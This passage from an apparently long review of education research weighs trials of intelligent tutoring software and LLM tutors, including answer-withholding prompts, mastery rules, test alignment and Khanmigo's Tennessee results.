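| Cognitive Tutor in high schools, year two | Standardised | 0.22 SD |

Reviews that pool many studies of intelligent tutoring systems report effects closer to the top row. VanLehn's 2011 review, as summarised in the University of Pennsylvania's *Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, estimated the benefit at 0.76 SD for systems that respond to each step, 0.79 SD for human tutors, and 0.31 SD for systems that respond only to the final answer. *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Kulik and Fletcher, 2016) found a median effect of 0.66 SD across 50 evaluations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to the 75th.

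Kulik and Fletcher also found that the size of the improvement depended heavily on whether researchers used a locally written test or a standardised one. They attribute this to alignment, meaning how closely the test matches what the system set out to teach. A locally written test usually covers just the skills students practised, while a standardised test covers a year or more of maths, including topics the system did not teach.

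Suppose a tutor raises scores by 0.6 SD on the topics it teaches, and those topics make up a quarter of a standardised test. If students who do well on one topic generally do well on the others, the same learning will raise scores on the whole test by only about 0.15 SD.

A closely aligned test can also make a tutor look more effective than it is. If its questions look just like the tutor's exercises, only the students who used the tutor have practised that format, as happened with the theorem questions in the self-explanation experiment. Small, short studies also differ from large trials in that the researchers are often in the room and everyone actually uses the software. So the drop from 0.6 to 0.18 SD isn't all due to the test.

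The type of study also matters. Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper, in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, looked only at maths in schools, mostly compared with ordinary lessons. Across 34 groups of students, they found no harm and "perhaps a small positive effect". Ma, Adesope and colleagues, in *Intelligent Tutoring Systems and Learning Outcomes*, examined whether results varied with the kind of teaching the comparison group received and the kind of knowledge tested. This is a sensible precaution because a tutoring system could teach better than a textbook but no better than a teacher.

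Even within one standardised test, a course's measured effect depends on which questions are included. Sales, Prihar and colleagues reanalysed the Cognitive Tutor trial in *The Effect of an Intelligent Tutor on Performance on Specific Posttest Problems* to estimate the course's effect on each of the exam's 32 questions. In the first year, high school students with the course did worse on several questions about rearranging algebraic expressions. In the second year, those with the course did noticeably better on questions about the graphs of functions. The same course would have looked better on an exam with more questions about graphs and fewer about rearranging expressions. Effects varied even more from question to question in middle schools, where the average effect was near zero but the course seemed to help with some questions and hurt with others.

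A trial of a tutoring rule would ideally include both a test of the practised skills and a broader maths test. The first is more likely to detect a small effect, and the second shows whether the effect matters for a student's maths as a whole.

### The 5 percent problem

Companies that sell maths software often report effects at least as large as RAND's. Laurence Holt's *The 5 Percent Problem* (Education Next, 2024) lists effects of 0.26 SD for Khan Academy, 0.22 for i-Ready, 0.20 for DreamBox and 0.14 for IXL, all for students who used the program as recommended.

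In Khan Academy's study of 99 school districts, 4.7% of students used the software for the recommended 30 minutes or more a week. Holt says the share is similarly low for the other products. If the software caused the whole 0.26 SD gain among that 4.7%, and everyone else gained nothing, the average gain across all students would be about 0.012 SD, which is too small for any school to notice.

Even the gain among heavy users may not be due to the software, as these students might have done just as well with a book of exercises. Students who do the recommended half-hour every week are probably more motivated than others, or have parents who make sure they do it. Their teachers may also be keener on the program or have fitted it into their lessons better. A Harvard study of DreamBox found that teachers' and schools' practices explained more of the differences in use than students' preferences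 did.

The RAND and ASSISTments trials avoid this problem by reporting intention-to-treat effects, which include students who barely used the software. An effect of 0.18 SD across all students is therefore more impressive than one of 0.26 SD among a self-selected 5% of students. Darling-Aduana and Capers (2026), in *Evaluating a Personalized Online Learning Tool for Academic Recovery*, found that using i-Ready was associated with better standardised test results in one southeastern US district, especially for Black students, boys and those who qualified for free or reduced-price school meals. This is encouraging, but it is open to the same doubts as other studies based on use.

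A rule can also cause low use. Stacy Marple, a researcher who has studied several of these programs, visited a class whose software offered video explanations to struggling students. The program counted watching a video as taking a hint and deducted points for it, which could force the student to restart the problem set. Few students ever watched one. The rule's designers presumably wanted students to try for themselves before asking for help. Because the logs would show few hints used, the rule would appear to be working.

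### Whole systems and single rules

The RAND trial can't separate the effect of the mastery rule from that of the rest of the course. It also can't separate the effect of the software from that of the textbooks and training, a limitation RAND acknowledged, according to K-12 Dive, an education news site. Teachers with the course also reported using more group work, which may have raised the scores.

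The Maine trial has the same limitation. Students got instant feedback, hints and practice sets, while their teachers got daily reports and coaching. The researchers had hoped to learn which parts mattered. Murphy, Roschelle and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Efficacy, Moderators and Mediators for an Online Mathematics Homework Intervention*, found that teachers used the reports to target their teaching, but it was unclear whether this accounted for any of the gains. Sales and colleagues checked whether students improved most on the topics they had practised most in ASSISTments, and found no such pattern. This doesn't show that the practice was useless, because their matching of exercises to exam questions was rough and practice in one area of maths can help in others. It is still not known which part of ASSISTments works.

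Researchers tested a similar course from the same publisher, Cognitive Tutor Geometry, in eight high schools near Baltimore. Like the algebra course, it combined a textbook with software that let students work at their own pace. Each teacher taught one class with the course and another without it, so differences between teachers couldn't explain the result. According to the What Works Clearinghouse, students who took the course did significantly worse, by the equivalent of eight percentile points for an average student. Anyone who credits the mastery rule with the gains in algebra needs to explain why students did worse in geometry.

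Whole-system trials are still useful to someone who has to write a rule. They show whether a system that includes the rule helps in ordinary schools, where teachers have exams to prepare for and will override the software when it gets in their way. This matters because a rule that works only while researchers are watching is of little use. The trials also suggest how large an effect to expect from a single rule. If a year-long course raises standardised scores by about 0.2 SD, one rule within it will probably have a smaller effect, unless other parts of the course cancel it out. Detecting an effect that small would take a great many students.

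Researchers can use the logs to choose which rule to test. In the Cognitive Tutor trial, students ran out of problems in about one section in seven, and the software always moved them on. A future version could choose at random between moving such students on and giving them a worked example followed by more practice. The rest of the course would be the same for both groups, and an end-of-year exam would show which group had learned more algebra.

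## Trials that change the instructions given to an LLM tutor

LLM tutors make it easy to run experiments on rules. Researchers can write two sets of instructions for the same model, randomly assign students to one or the other, and compare their scores on a test taken without help. Most researchers who have tried this changed several things at once, so it takes some work to tell which change caused the difference in scores.

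### Telling the tutor not to give the answer

The best-known of these trials took place at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports results for nearly 1,000 students. The preprint was titled *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*.

About 50 classes in grades 9 to 11 each had four 90-minute maths sessions. In every session, a teacher went over a topic, the students worked on practice problems, and then they took a closed-book exam without laptops. Each exam problem tested the same idea as a practice problem. The researchers randomly divided the classes into three groups, within the limits of the timetable, and the groups differed only in the practice period. One group had the textbook and their notes. The other two also had a laptop with a GPT-4 tutor.

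The researchers wrote a short prompt for the plain tutor, telling GPT-4 to help the student through the problem. The prompt included the line "Please follow the student's instructions carefully." Students' most common message was "What is the answer?", and the tutor usually gave one.

The guarded tutor had about a page of instructions. It was supposed to:

- ask students to show their work and say where they were stuck before it gave any help
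- start with as little information as possible, and give more if the student kept struggling
- never give the full solution, even if the student tried to override its instructions
- tell students whether their answer was right.

Teachers at the school also supplied a correct solution to each problem and a list of common mistakes, with advice on how to respond to them. All of this went into the guarded tutor's prompt.

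The average marks, after adjusting for students' earlier grades and other differences, were:

| Help during practice | Practice problems | Unaided exam |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Plain GPT-4 tutor | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| Guarded GPT-4 tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

Practice marks were 48% higher with the plain tutor and 127% higher with the guarded tutor than in the textbook group, so both tutors would have looked successful on practice marks alone. On the exam, students who had used the plain tutor scored 17% (about 0.2 SD) lower than the textbook group, while those who had used the guarded tutor did about as well as the textbook group.

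The guarded tutor removed a harm but did not improve exam scores. The 95% confidence interval for its effect on those scores runs from about −0.11 to +0.08 SD, so the trial didn't miss a large benefit.

Whether this counts as success depends on what students would otherwise use. If they would have used ordinary ChatGPT, the guarded tutor raised their exam scores by about 0.18 SD. If they would have worked from a textbook, it brought no gain on the exam, although running it took resources that included 52 laptops and two IT assistants.

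### Which part of the prompt mattered

The trial can't show that the answer-withholding rule removed the harm, because the guarded tutor also had the teachers' solutions and notes. These were a big advantage in 2023. When Bastani and colleagues asked the plain tutor for the answer to each of the 57 practice problems ten times, it was right only 51% of the time. The plain tutor may have done harm by teaching students wrong methods, and the guarded tutor may have avoided this because it had been given the right ones.

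The researchers checked whether wrong methods had caused the harm. If they had, students with the plain tutor should have done worst on exam problems whose practice versions GPT-4 tended to get wrong. Most of GPT-4's errors were mistakes in reasoning, and these lowered students' practice marks sharply but had no detectable effect on the matching exam problems. Students were apparently copying the tutor's answers, whether right or wrong, and learning little from them.

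The students' messages are consistent with this. Most students with the plain tutor used it to get solutions. Students with the guarded tutor sent more messages, spent 13% longer with it, and became more likely over the four sessions to offer their own attempts.

The rule is therefore more likely than the solutions to have removed the harm, but the evidence is indirect. The teachers' notes also gave the guarded tutor good questions to ask, such as what a student knows about the slopes of parallel lines. To separate the effect of the rule from that of the notes, the researchers would have needed two more groups, one using a tutor with the rule but no notes and the other using a tutor with the notes that was free to give the answer.

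Li, Liu and Ye came closer to testing the instructions alone in a 2026 working paper, *Is ChatGPT a Boon or a Bane for Learning?* According to *The Answer Machine*, a blog review of the paper, they ran a randomised trial with 583 students on 12 analytics courses at Chinese universities. During practice, some students had only a search engine, some had standard GPT-4, and some had the same GPT-4 with about 200 words of extra instructions. The instructions were to break the problem down, supply background knowledge, let students reach the answer independently and withhold the final answer.

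Students who used standard GPT-4 scored 7.14 points higher than the search-engine group in practice, but 4.18 points lower on a paper exam. Students who used the guided version scored 9.23 points higher on the exam than the search-engine group and 13.41 points higher than the standard GPT-4 group. The benefit remained in a test weeks later.

Both trials found that plain GPT-4 raised practice scores and lowered exam scores. They disagree on whether a guarded tutor is better than no AI at all. There are several possible reasons:

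- The Chinese students were older and already used to LLMs.
- Their tutor offered background knowledge, while the Turkish one was told to refuse help until the student had shown some work.
- A search engine may be a weaker alternative than a textbook written for the course.

Prior knowledge may matter too. In the Chinese trial, the guided version helped students more if they were already familiar with the course material. The Turkish students averaged less than a third of the marks on their exams, so many of them may have known too little to use a hint. However, Bastani and colleagues found little sign that their tutors affected some kinds of student more than others.

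Even the Chinese trial didn't test the sentence that forbids final answers on its own, since the same prompt also told GPT-4 how to teach. A tutor that refuses to give the answer and offers no other help might do much worse.

### Requiring three right answers in a row

A mastery rule restricts the student rather than the tutor. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues tested one in *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (2026), using NUMI, a maths practice platform they built for the purpose. More than 6,000 students in grades 6 to 8 at 20 schools in and around Chattanooga, Tennessee, used it for one class period in March 2026.

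The researchers suspected that an AI tutor and a mastery rule, which requires students to get three questions right in a row, would work better together. Students who can move on after a mistake have little reason to ask what went wrong. Under the rule, getting one answer from the tutor doesn't get them far, because they still have to solve the next question.

To test this they used a factorial design, which varies several things independently in the same experiment. When a student logged in, the software made three random choices:

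1. The student either had an AI tutor or didn't.
2. The student either had to get three answers in a row right before moving on, or could move on sooner.
3. The student practised one of two topics.

The design produced eight groups and lets researchers measure the effect of the tutor, the effect of the rule, and any extra effect of combining them. A week later, students took a four-question test without help, with two questions on the topic they had practised and two on the other topic. Someone who is good at tests will do well on both pairs, so any extra success on the practised pair comes from the practice.

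On the first exercise, among students without the AI tutor, the mastery rule had these effects:

| Measure | Effect of the mastery rule |
|---|---|
| Questions completed | +4.62 |
| Questions answered correctly | +1.23 |
| Time spent | +6.69 minutes |
| Share of students who got three in a row right | +28.7 percentage points |
| Test a week later | No clear difference |

The rule worked as designed, but it did not help students remember more. Only about a quarter of the extra questions they completed ended in a correct answer.

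Luck can account for some of the extra streaks. A student who has a 50% chance of getting each question right, and learns nothing along the way, has a one in eight chance of getting the first three right but about a 51% chance of getting three in a row at some point in ten questions. Students with both the rule and the AI tutor attempted almost ten questions on average. Other students may have understood the material on the day and forgotten it by the following week. Oreopoulos and colleagues can't tell how much each explanation contributed.

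This is a poor result for one version of a mastery rule, but it doesn't show that every version would fail. The students had a single class period, so more time on the first exercise left less for the second. A four-question test is also a coarse measure of learning, and the students who took it differed somewhat between the groups with and without the rule. A program that asked for five right answers in a row, or checked again a few days later, could get a better result, but a developer can't take a streak of correct answers as proof of learning.

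### Helping students correct their mistakes

NUMI's AI tutor mostly helped students after a wrong answer. Students without the tutor saw the worked solution after a mistake, while those with it first went through the problem in steps. The researchers had designed the tutor to avoid giving direct answers. After later mistakes, students with the tutor alternated between reading the solution and going through the steps. Before answering, they could sometimes also press a button for help getting started, which brought up a multiple-choice question about the first step, with one right option and one based on a likely misconception.

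Among students under the mastery rule, the tutor added almost three minutes to the time between a mistake and the next correct answer. But these students needed about one fewer attempt to answer correctly, and their next answer was 8.5 percentage points more likely to be right.

A week later, 40.2% of students with both the tutor and the mastery rule correctly answered the question on the first exercise they had practised, compared with 37.0% of students with only the rule. The two groups did equally well on the matching question from the topic they hadn't practised.

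The gap of about three percentage points (roughly 0.06 SD) is only marginally significant (*p* = 0.065). If the tutor made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 6.5% of the time. The gap is small, but so was the benefit of the practice itself, which raised scores on the same exercise by about 4.3 points among students with neither the tutor nor the rule.

Oreopoulos and colleagues focused on this question because nearly everyone reached the first exercise, whereas the tutor and the rule both affected who reached the second. That is a sensible reason, but this was also the most encouraging of several results. On a broader measure that used all four questions, the estimated extra benefit of combining the tutor with the rule was positive but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. However, the website was slow early in the week, which would have hampered the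 AI tutor more than the ordinary software. The idea that the tutor and the rule work better together is still promising but unproven.

*Turning Errors into Successes* (Asher, Cao and Carvalho, 2026) reports a more closely controlled test of help after mistakes. An ordinary chatbot waits for students to ask for help, and they often don't, as happened in the Khanmigo trial. Asher and colleagues built a tutor that started a conversation after every answer.

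They recruited 400 American adults online, choosing only people who had failed to write an equation for a simple problem about fencing. Each participant worked on three practice problems. After each answer, participants received one of four kinds of feedback, depending on the group that chance had put them in:

- the correct equation and nothing else
- the correct equation with a general explanation
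- the same explanation plus, after a mistake, a short account of that mistake by Gemini 3.5 Flash
- a chat in which Gemini 3.5 Flash withheld the answer and asked guiding questions.

One problem was about a yard with 500 feet of fencing and a 10-foot gate in one side. A participant in the chat group left out a whole side of the yard. The tutor asked what the perimeter would be with no gate, and then whether the gate took up all of that side or only part of it. The participant worked out that the equation should be 2*x* + 2*y* − 10 = 500.

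If the participant still hadn't found the equation after six replies, the tutor stopped withholding it and explained it, much as an older tutoring system ends its hints with the answer. Participants in the chat group corrected 64% of their errors with the tutor's help.

Everyone took a test immediately afterwards. On three questions that were harder versions of the practice problems, the chat group scored 54% and the two groups with explanations averaged 45%, a benefit of 0.24 SD for the chat group. The benefit did not extend beyond the skills they had practised. The groups did equally well on a question about a fence with a missing side and on a challenge question that combined several features.

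Asher and colleagues had publicly predicted that the chat would not improve learning, so the result went against their expectations. But it only just reached significance (*p* = 0.048), and it rests on an average of two rather different comparison groups. People who read the general explanation scored 48%, while those who also read about their own mistake scored 42%. Before adjusting for pre-test scores, the chat group scored only about six points higher than people who read an ordinary written explanation.

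Another problem is that the chat group practised for 13.3 minutes on average, while the groups with explanations practised for about seven. At their usual pace, people in those groups could have done almost three more problems in the extra six minutes, doubling their practice. Asher and colleagues expect guided correction to work better for people with large gaps in their knowledge when practice time is equal, but they haven't tested this.

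Besides withholding the answer, the chat differed from the explanations by giving participants another try, asking smaller questions, and being friendly and encouraging. Much of the benefit might come from making people try again until they succeed, which a program could do without an LLM.

### Rules about how students use the tutor

A developer could also leave the tutor's replies unchanged and restrict when students can ask for them, for example by requiring students to read the chapter first. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) found signs that such a rule hurts rather than helps. They had expected it to help, and many teachers would want it.

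In February 2025, 334 university students in Berlin had 25 minutes to study part of an economics textbook. One group had only the text. Another had the text and a GPT-4-based tutor throughout, and a third group could open the tutor only after ten minutes of reading. All the students then took a 25-question test without the book or the tutor, and earned money for correct answers.

Students with unrestricted access to the tutor scored 0.34 SD higher than those with only the text. Students who had to wait scored 0.13 SD higher than the text-only group, but this difference was not statistically significant. The 0.21 SD gap between the two tutor groups was marginally significant (*p* = 0.066), so the trial is stronger evidence that the waiting rule has no large benefit than that it does harm.

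These students mostly didn't have the problem the rule was meant to prevent. Those with free access read for nearly six minutes before asking anything, then used the tutor more as they went on. They sent about six messages each, slightly fewer than the students who had to wait, who sent a burst of messages as soon as the chat opened. Fischer and colleagues suggest that the waiting students had built up confusions while reading, and that it works better to clear up each one as it arises. A simpler explanation is that the rule gave them ten fewer minutes with a useful tutor.

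Unrestricted access to GPT-4 reduced learning in Turkey and increased it in Berlin. The task may explain the difference. The Turkish students were practising problems, which GPT-4 could solve for them. The Berlin students were trying to understand a text, and reading an explanation of it is closer to the work they were supposed to do. A rule that protects learning when students practise problems may therefore hinder it when they read.

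Teachers can also give rules to the students. In *Beyond Access*, Amanlou, Amou-Jafari and colleagues (2026) gave two groups of statistics students in Tehran the same model, GPT-4o-mini, on the same platform. They trained one group to follow six rules, such as asking for the reasoning before the answer and requesting help one step at a time. Three raters then read the transcripts to see whether students followed the rules. The trained students followed an average of 3.2 of the six, compared with 2.4 for students who had never been told about them.

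Checking the transcripts was a good idea, because it measured how users responded as well as what the researchers told them. But for the test score analysis, the researchers regrouped four students according to how they had behaved. Students who ask thoughtful questions may already be better at statistics, so regrouping them brings back the selection bias that the original groups were meant to avoid. Only 37 students remained in the final analysis. The trained group's promising quiz scores are therefore weak evidence that the rules improved learning, as Amanlou and colleagues acknowledge.

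### What students believed they had learned

Surveying students is much easier than arranging an exam, but in these trials it would often have given the wrong result. The Turkish students who used the plain tutor did worse on the exam but didn't think they had, or that they had learned less. Those with the guarded tutor wrongly thought they had done significantly better than the textbook group. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's own magazine, reports that even high-achieving students were too optimistic.

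In Berlin, the students who had to wait for the tutor enjoyed preparing for the test more than those with only the text. They were also more confident about their scores, even though they hadn't done significantly better. Students in all three groups recommended, on average, reading for more than 15 minutes before turning to an AI tutor, which suggests they would have approved of the waiting rule.

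The adults in the fencing experiment were right that the guided chat had helped, but they overrated it. They rated how well the session had prepared them 0.52 SD higher than the groups with explanations did, about twice the difference on the practised skills. They also found the chat less frustrating, even though it took nearly twice as long. A tutor that withholds answers needn't annoy people, at least when it is friendly and gives the answer after six replies, though these participants were being paid to stay.

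A rule that works in a supervised classroom could achieve much less for homework, because unsupervised students at home can switch to an ordinary chatbot within seconds. In the Turkish trial, a teacher and a member of the research staff watched each class to make sure that nobody opened another website. The review of the Chinese trial reports that students used the standard version 12.9% more often than the guided version, even though they rated the guided version as more useful.

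### Comparing tests, delays and alternatives

The trials are hard to line up because they differ in almost everything that affects the size of a result.

| Trial | What the researchers varied | Model | When students took the unaided test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Rule against full solutions, together with teachers' solutions and notes | GPT-4, 2023 | Same session | About 0.18 SD better than the plain tutor; no better than a textbook |
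| Li, Liu and Ye | Instructions to guide students and withhold the final answer | GPT-4 | Paper exam, and again weeks later | 13.41 points better than plain GPT-4; 9.23 better than a search engine |
| Oreopoulos and colleagues | Mastery rule, without AI | None | One week later | No clear difference |
| Oreopoulos and colleagues | AI tutor, with the mastery rule | An LLM in March 2026 | One week later | About 3 percentage points better on practised material, marginally significant |
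| Asher and colleagues | Guiding questions in place of explanations | Gemini 3.5 Flash, 2026 | Same session | 0.24 SD better on practised skills; no difference beyond them |
| Fischer and colleagues | Ten-minute wait before using the tutor | GPT-4-based tutor, February 2025 | Same session | 0.21 SD worse than free access, marginally significant |

The measured benefit of a guarded tutor depends most on what it is compared with. It looks largest against a plain chatbot that gives students solutions. Compared with a textbook or a worked solution, guarded tutors had little or no benefit except in the Chinese trial. So a rule against giving answers may mainly prevent a harm that the chatbot introduced. Preventing that harm would still be worthwhile, since so many students now use chatbots, but it is a smaller achievement than teaching them more than a book would.

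The type of test matters too. Most of these trials used tests closely aligned with the practice problems, and the fencing experiment shows how easily an effect can disappear on other kinds of test. Homework scores are no substitute for an unaided test. In *Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough* (2026), students on a university course in mathematical proof who had access to LLM help did better on homework but no better on exams.

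Three of the six results come from tests taken minutes after practice. Students forget a good deal in a week, and a method that makes practice slower and harder can look bad at first and better later, or the reverse. The NUMI experiment left a proper delay before its test and found one of the smallest effects. The delay may not be the reason, because practice lasted only one class period and the comparison group had worked solutions. The Chinese trial is the only one here that found a large benefit weeks later, so it would be worth repeating.

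### Whether the results apply to newer models

GPT-4 got about half of the practice problems in the Turkish trial wrong when students asked for the answer. A current model would seldom get one wrong. A developer who repeated the trial today could therefore leave out the teachers' solutions and test only the rule against giving answers.

Better models might not remove the harm from the plain tutor. If students did badly on the exam because they had copied answers in practice, a more accurate tutor would give them better answers to copy, raising their practice marks without preparing them any better for the exam. But a newer model might explain its answers so well that students learn from reading them, and then the rule would do less good than it did in 2023.

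There is little evidence on which of these is right. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant difference in learning effects between studies that used ChatGPT-3.5 and studies that used ChatGPT-4. The researchers suggest that the tasks rarely required the stronger model's abilities. Both models are now several generations old, and the studies differed in much more than the model.

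*StudentBench* (2026), a study of tutoring for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, includes a pilot that compared short and long instructions with three newer models: Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5. Students' average gains were higher with the short instructions for all three models. None of the differences was statistically significant, and the researchers didn't assign all the versions at random over the same period, so the pilot can't show that short instructions are better. It still gives developers a reason to test a long list of teaching rules against a much shorter one before assuming that the extra rules help.

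## Trials of whole LLM tutors in classes and schools

A school considering buying an LLM tutor wants to know whether its students will learn more with the tutor than without it over a term or a year, with ordinary teachers in charge. Researchers have begun to test this by giving some students a complete tutor, including its rules, while others carry on as before. These trials can't isolate the effect of a single instruction, but they follow students who are free to ignore the tutor, as many do.

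### Khanmigo in Tennessee

*One Click Away* reports on Philip Oreopoulos and Nina Low's trial of an AI tutor in public schools, probably the largest and longest such trial yet. It covered 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, over two school years, from 2024 to 2026. The students were behind in maths and already attended a daily remedial session of 25 to 40 minutes, in groups of about four to eight.

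In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades. Students in those grades spent the session practising on Khan Academy, which picked exercises to match their latest test scores. They could open a chat window with Khanmigo in one click. Khanmigo was instructed to give hints, questions and step-by-step prompts, and not to supply answers. The other grades kept their usual remedial lessons, which in 14 of the 18 schools included other maths software.

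The researchers measured learning with the district's standardised maths test, which students take three times a year. In the first year, students assigned to Khan Academy and Khanmigo gained 0.02 SD more than the others, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the second year they gained 0.08 SD more. The average over both years was 0.06 SD a year, which is marginally significant. The difference between the years could be due to chance, although students also practised almost twice as long in the second year (10.8 hours, up from 5.7).

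The gains were small, but the licence cost only about $15 per student per year, and the schools were already paying staff to run the sessions.

The AI tutor may have contributed very little to these gains. An earlier study of Khan Academy without Khanmigo, using the same test, estimated an average gain of 0.0047 SD per hour of practice, and 0.0086 SD in the classrooms that used it most efficiently. At those rates, 10.8 hours of practice would raise scores by 0.05 to 0.09 SD without any AI. The comparison is rough, because the earlier study wasn't randomised. Many of the Tennessee comparison students were also using rival software, so the programme's benefit over having no software could be larger than 0.08 SD.

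Oreopoulos and Low also compared students who had the tutor with one another. Those who mastered more skills each week improved more on the test. Those who chatted more with Khanmigo also improved slightly more, but this link disappeared when the researchers compared students who had mastered similar numbers of skills. These comparisons can't show whether chatting helped, because a good chat might work by helping a student master a skill, and because nobody assigned students to chat more or less.

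### How students used Khanmigo

The message logs suggest a simple reason for the tutor's small contribution. The researchers matched them to exercise records for 563 students in the second year. About 96% of these students sent Khanmigo at least one message, so nearly everyone knew it was there. But the median student wrote to it on only a third of the days they practised, and in 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. (An exercise session here means the time from starting one exercise to starting the next.)

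Most of the messages contained little mathematics:

| Kind of message | Share |
|---|---|
| A bare answer to one of Khanmigo's questions, such as a number | 39.4% |
| A click on a suggested prompt, such as a request for help solving the problem | 24.2% |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| Low effort, such as "idk" or a request for the answer | 12.6% |
| Off task, such as a request for a joke | 9.3% |

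The 14.5% amounts to about 24 messages per student over the school year. The bare answers are harder to judge, because a student who types "48" may have thought hard or guessed, and students will send bare numbers when the tutor asks for them.

Among students still in the remedial programme, weekly practice rose from 42 to 48 minutes over the second year, but the number of chats stayed at about 2.6 a week. In January 2026 Khan Academy made the chat window open by default, but the share of sessions with a message didn't detectably change.

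The rule against giving answers may have put some students off asking Khanmigo for help. Answering a tutor's questions takes effort, and students can't be sure it will help. The trial can't test this explanation because no group had a version of Khanmigo that gave answers.

### What a compliance rate would have missed

Students made mistakes in 56,362 exercise sessions and sent Khanmigo no message in 47,000 of them. A hint might have helped most in those sessions, but an audit of Khanmigo's replies would have had no conversations from them to grade. If such an audit had found that Khanmigo never gave away an answer, Khan Academy could have reported 100% compliance despite these gaps.

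The auditor would also have passed conversations that didn't help the student. In one exchange, which the researchers paraphrased to protect the student's privacy, a student asked for the answer, saying the question was already marked wrong and there was no point in doing it again. A tutor that replied with another guiding question would comply with the rule even if the student never read the reply.

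As with the invented Tutor A, better compliance can add little when students rarely talk to the tutor. A generous assumption is that a conversation with Khanmigo doubles what a student learns from a mistake if the tutor follows its rule, and adds nothing otherwise. A student who has such a conversation after 17% of mistakes would then learn at most 17% more from mistakes overall. Raising compliance from 95% to 100% would account for less than one percentage point of that gain. Getting the student to talk to the tutor after half of all mistakes would add another 33 points.

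### Sal Khan's reading of the trial

Khan, the founder and chief executive of Khan Academy, thinks the main results understate the programme's benefit. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, he prefers to "anchor on" a gain of 0.14 SD, the estimated effect of taking part for the whole second year.

The larger figure comes from an analysis in which Oreopoulos and Low included students who had left the remedial programme. Students leave when their scores improve, and by the last term about two in five had left. If the software works, more of its students leave, and those who remain are the ones it helped least. Comparing only the students who stayed would therefore understate the software's effect.

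But keeping them in means that the 0.08 SD effect is an average over many students who had stopped using the software. To estimate the effect on participants, the researchers divided it by the participation rate, which was about 60%:

0.084 ÷ 0.6 = 0.14 SD

Khan describes this as the result of isolating the students who stayed all year, which is the comparison the researchers avoided. As a check, they did restrict the sample to students still in the programme, and the estimated gain per term hardly changed (0.039 SD instead of 0.040). The calculation also assumes that students who left kept no benefit from their earlier practice. If they kept some, 0.14 SD is too high. Dividing by 0.6 also enlarges the margin of error along with the effect, so the larger number is not stronger evidence.

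Khan is right that the comparison was demanding, since most of the comparison schools were using other software, and that schools find these students hard to help. The estimate for participants is useful to a district that wants to know how much an hour in the programme helps students, but it is an estimate for the whole programme. "Participation" means having a place in the remedial sessions, so a student could participate all year without writing to Khanmigo.

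### The University of Maryland's study assistant

A trial at the University of Maryland had a much worse result. The university asked its education researchers to test its own AI study assistant before offering it to all students. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) reports on 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors in autumn 2025. The researchers grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses, then randomly chose which of them would add the assistant to their course websites. The assistant ran on GPT-4o and used course materials the instructor had selected.

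In comparisons between sections of the same course, students with access to the assistant got final grades 0.37 SD lower than students without it. They also viewed fewer pages of the course website and visited it on fewer days. Their recorded participation in online discussions, assignments and quizzes was 0.90 SD lower. The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for first-generation students as for other students.

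Liu and colleagues suggest that the assistant may have replaced other learning activities. Asking it for a deadline instead of looking the date up would be harmless, but skipping a quiz is more serious. In surveys, students who used the assistant were also more likely than non-users in the same classes to say they asked their instructors fewer questions.

In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, Bartanen (2026), an education professor, doubts that the assistant had these effects, because only about 15% of the students with access ever opened it, and about 40% of those had just one session. In most courses, almost no one used it. Bartanen would have expected a trial with so little take-up to find no effect.

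A quick calculation supports this objection. If 15% of students in the matched sections also opened the assistant, and it affected only those students, it must have lowered their grades by an average of 0.37 ÷ 0.15, or about 2.5 SD. A drop that large would move a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 1%, in many cases after a single session.

The assistant may have affected students who never opened it. In *Students Got an AI Tutor Built for Their Class*, the pseudonymous blogger L O L G O P (2026) reports that grades fell among non-users too, and suggests that an official AI tool may have made using AI seem expected or permissible. Students might then have turned to ordinary chatbots for their coursework. This is plausible, but the university's usage logs would not record it.

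Chance is at least as good an explanation. The trial had thousands of students but only 30 instructors, and fewer in the matched sections. Instructors decide how many quizzes to post and how strictly to grade. If a few strict graders happened to be in the group with the assistant, all their students' grades would be lower. The estimated loss across all the courses was smaller. It was 0.29 SD and only marginally significant in an earlier-format version of the paper, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues).

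The trial is a poor test of answer-withholding because the assistant answered directly by default. It had a tutor mode that guided students towards an answer, but only two instructors had it switched on at the end of term. About 74% of students' requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and 0.7% were for feedback on their own work. A developer could have confirmed that the tutor mode always followed its rules without learning that almost no class was using it.

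The university has not rolled out the assistant. Its provost told Palmer, "We don't have clear findings from the study" (*Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*, 2026).

### A physics tutor at Harvard

The most impressive result for an LLM tutor comes from a large introductory physics course at Harvard. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared a lesson taught by a tutor built for the course with an active-learning class, in which students work on problems and discuss them rather than just listen to a lecture.

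Every student had one lesson of each kind, in randomised order. This crossover design compares each student with themselves, so the result can't come from one group being more able than the other. On tests straight after the lessons, students gained roughly twice as much from the AI tutor as from the class. A good active-learning class is also harder to beat than a textbook or a page of hints.

Harvard's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024) reported that the preliminary findings had inspired other large classes at the university to try the approach. Those classes would be using a tutor week after week, which the trial hadn't tested. Doubling the gain from one lesson, on a test of that lesson, is also very different from doubling what students learn in a year. A school therefore can't compare the result with the 0.06 SD from Tennessee and conclude that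 Harvard's tutor is many times better.

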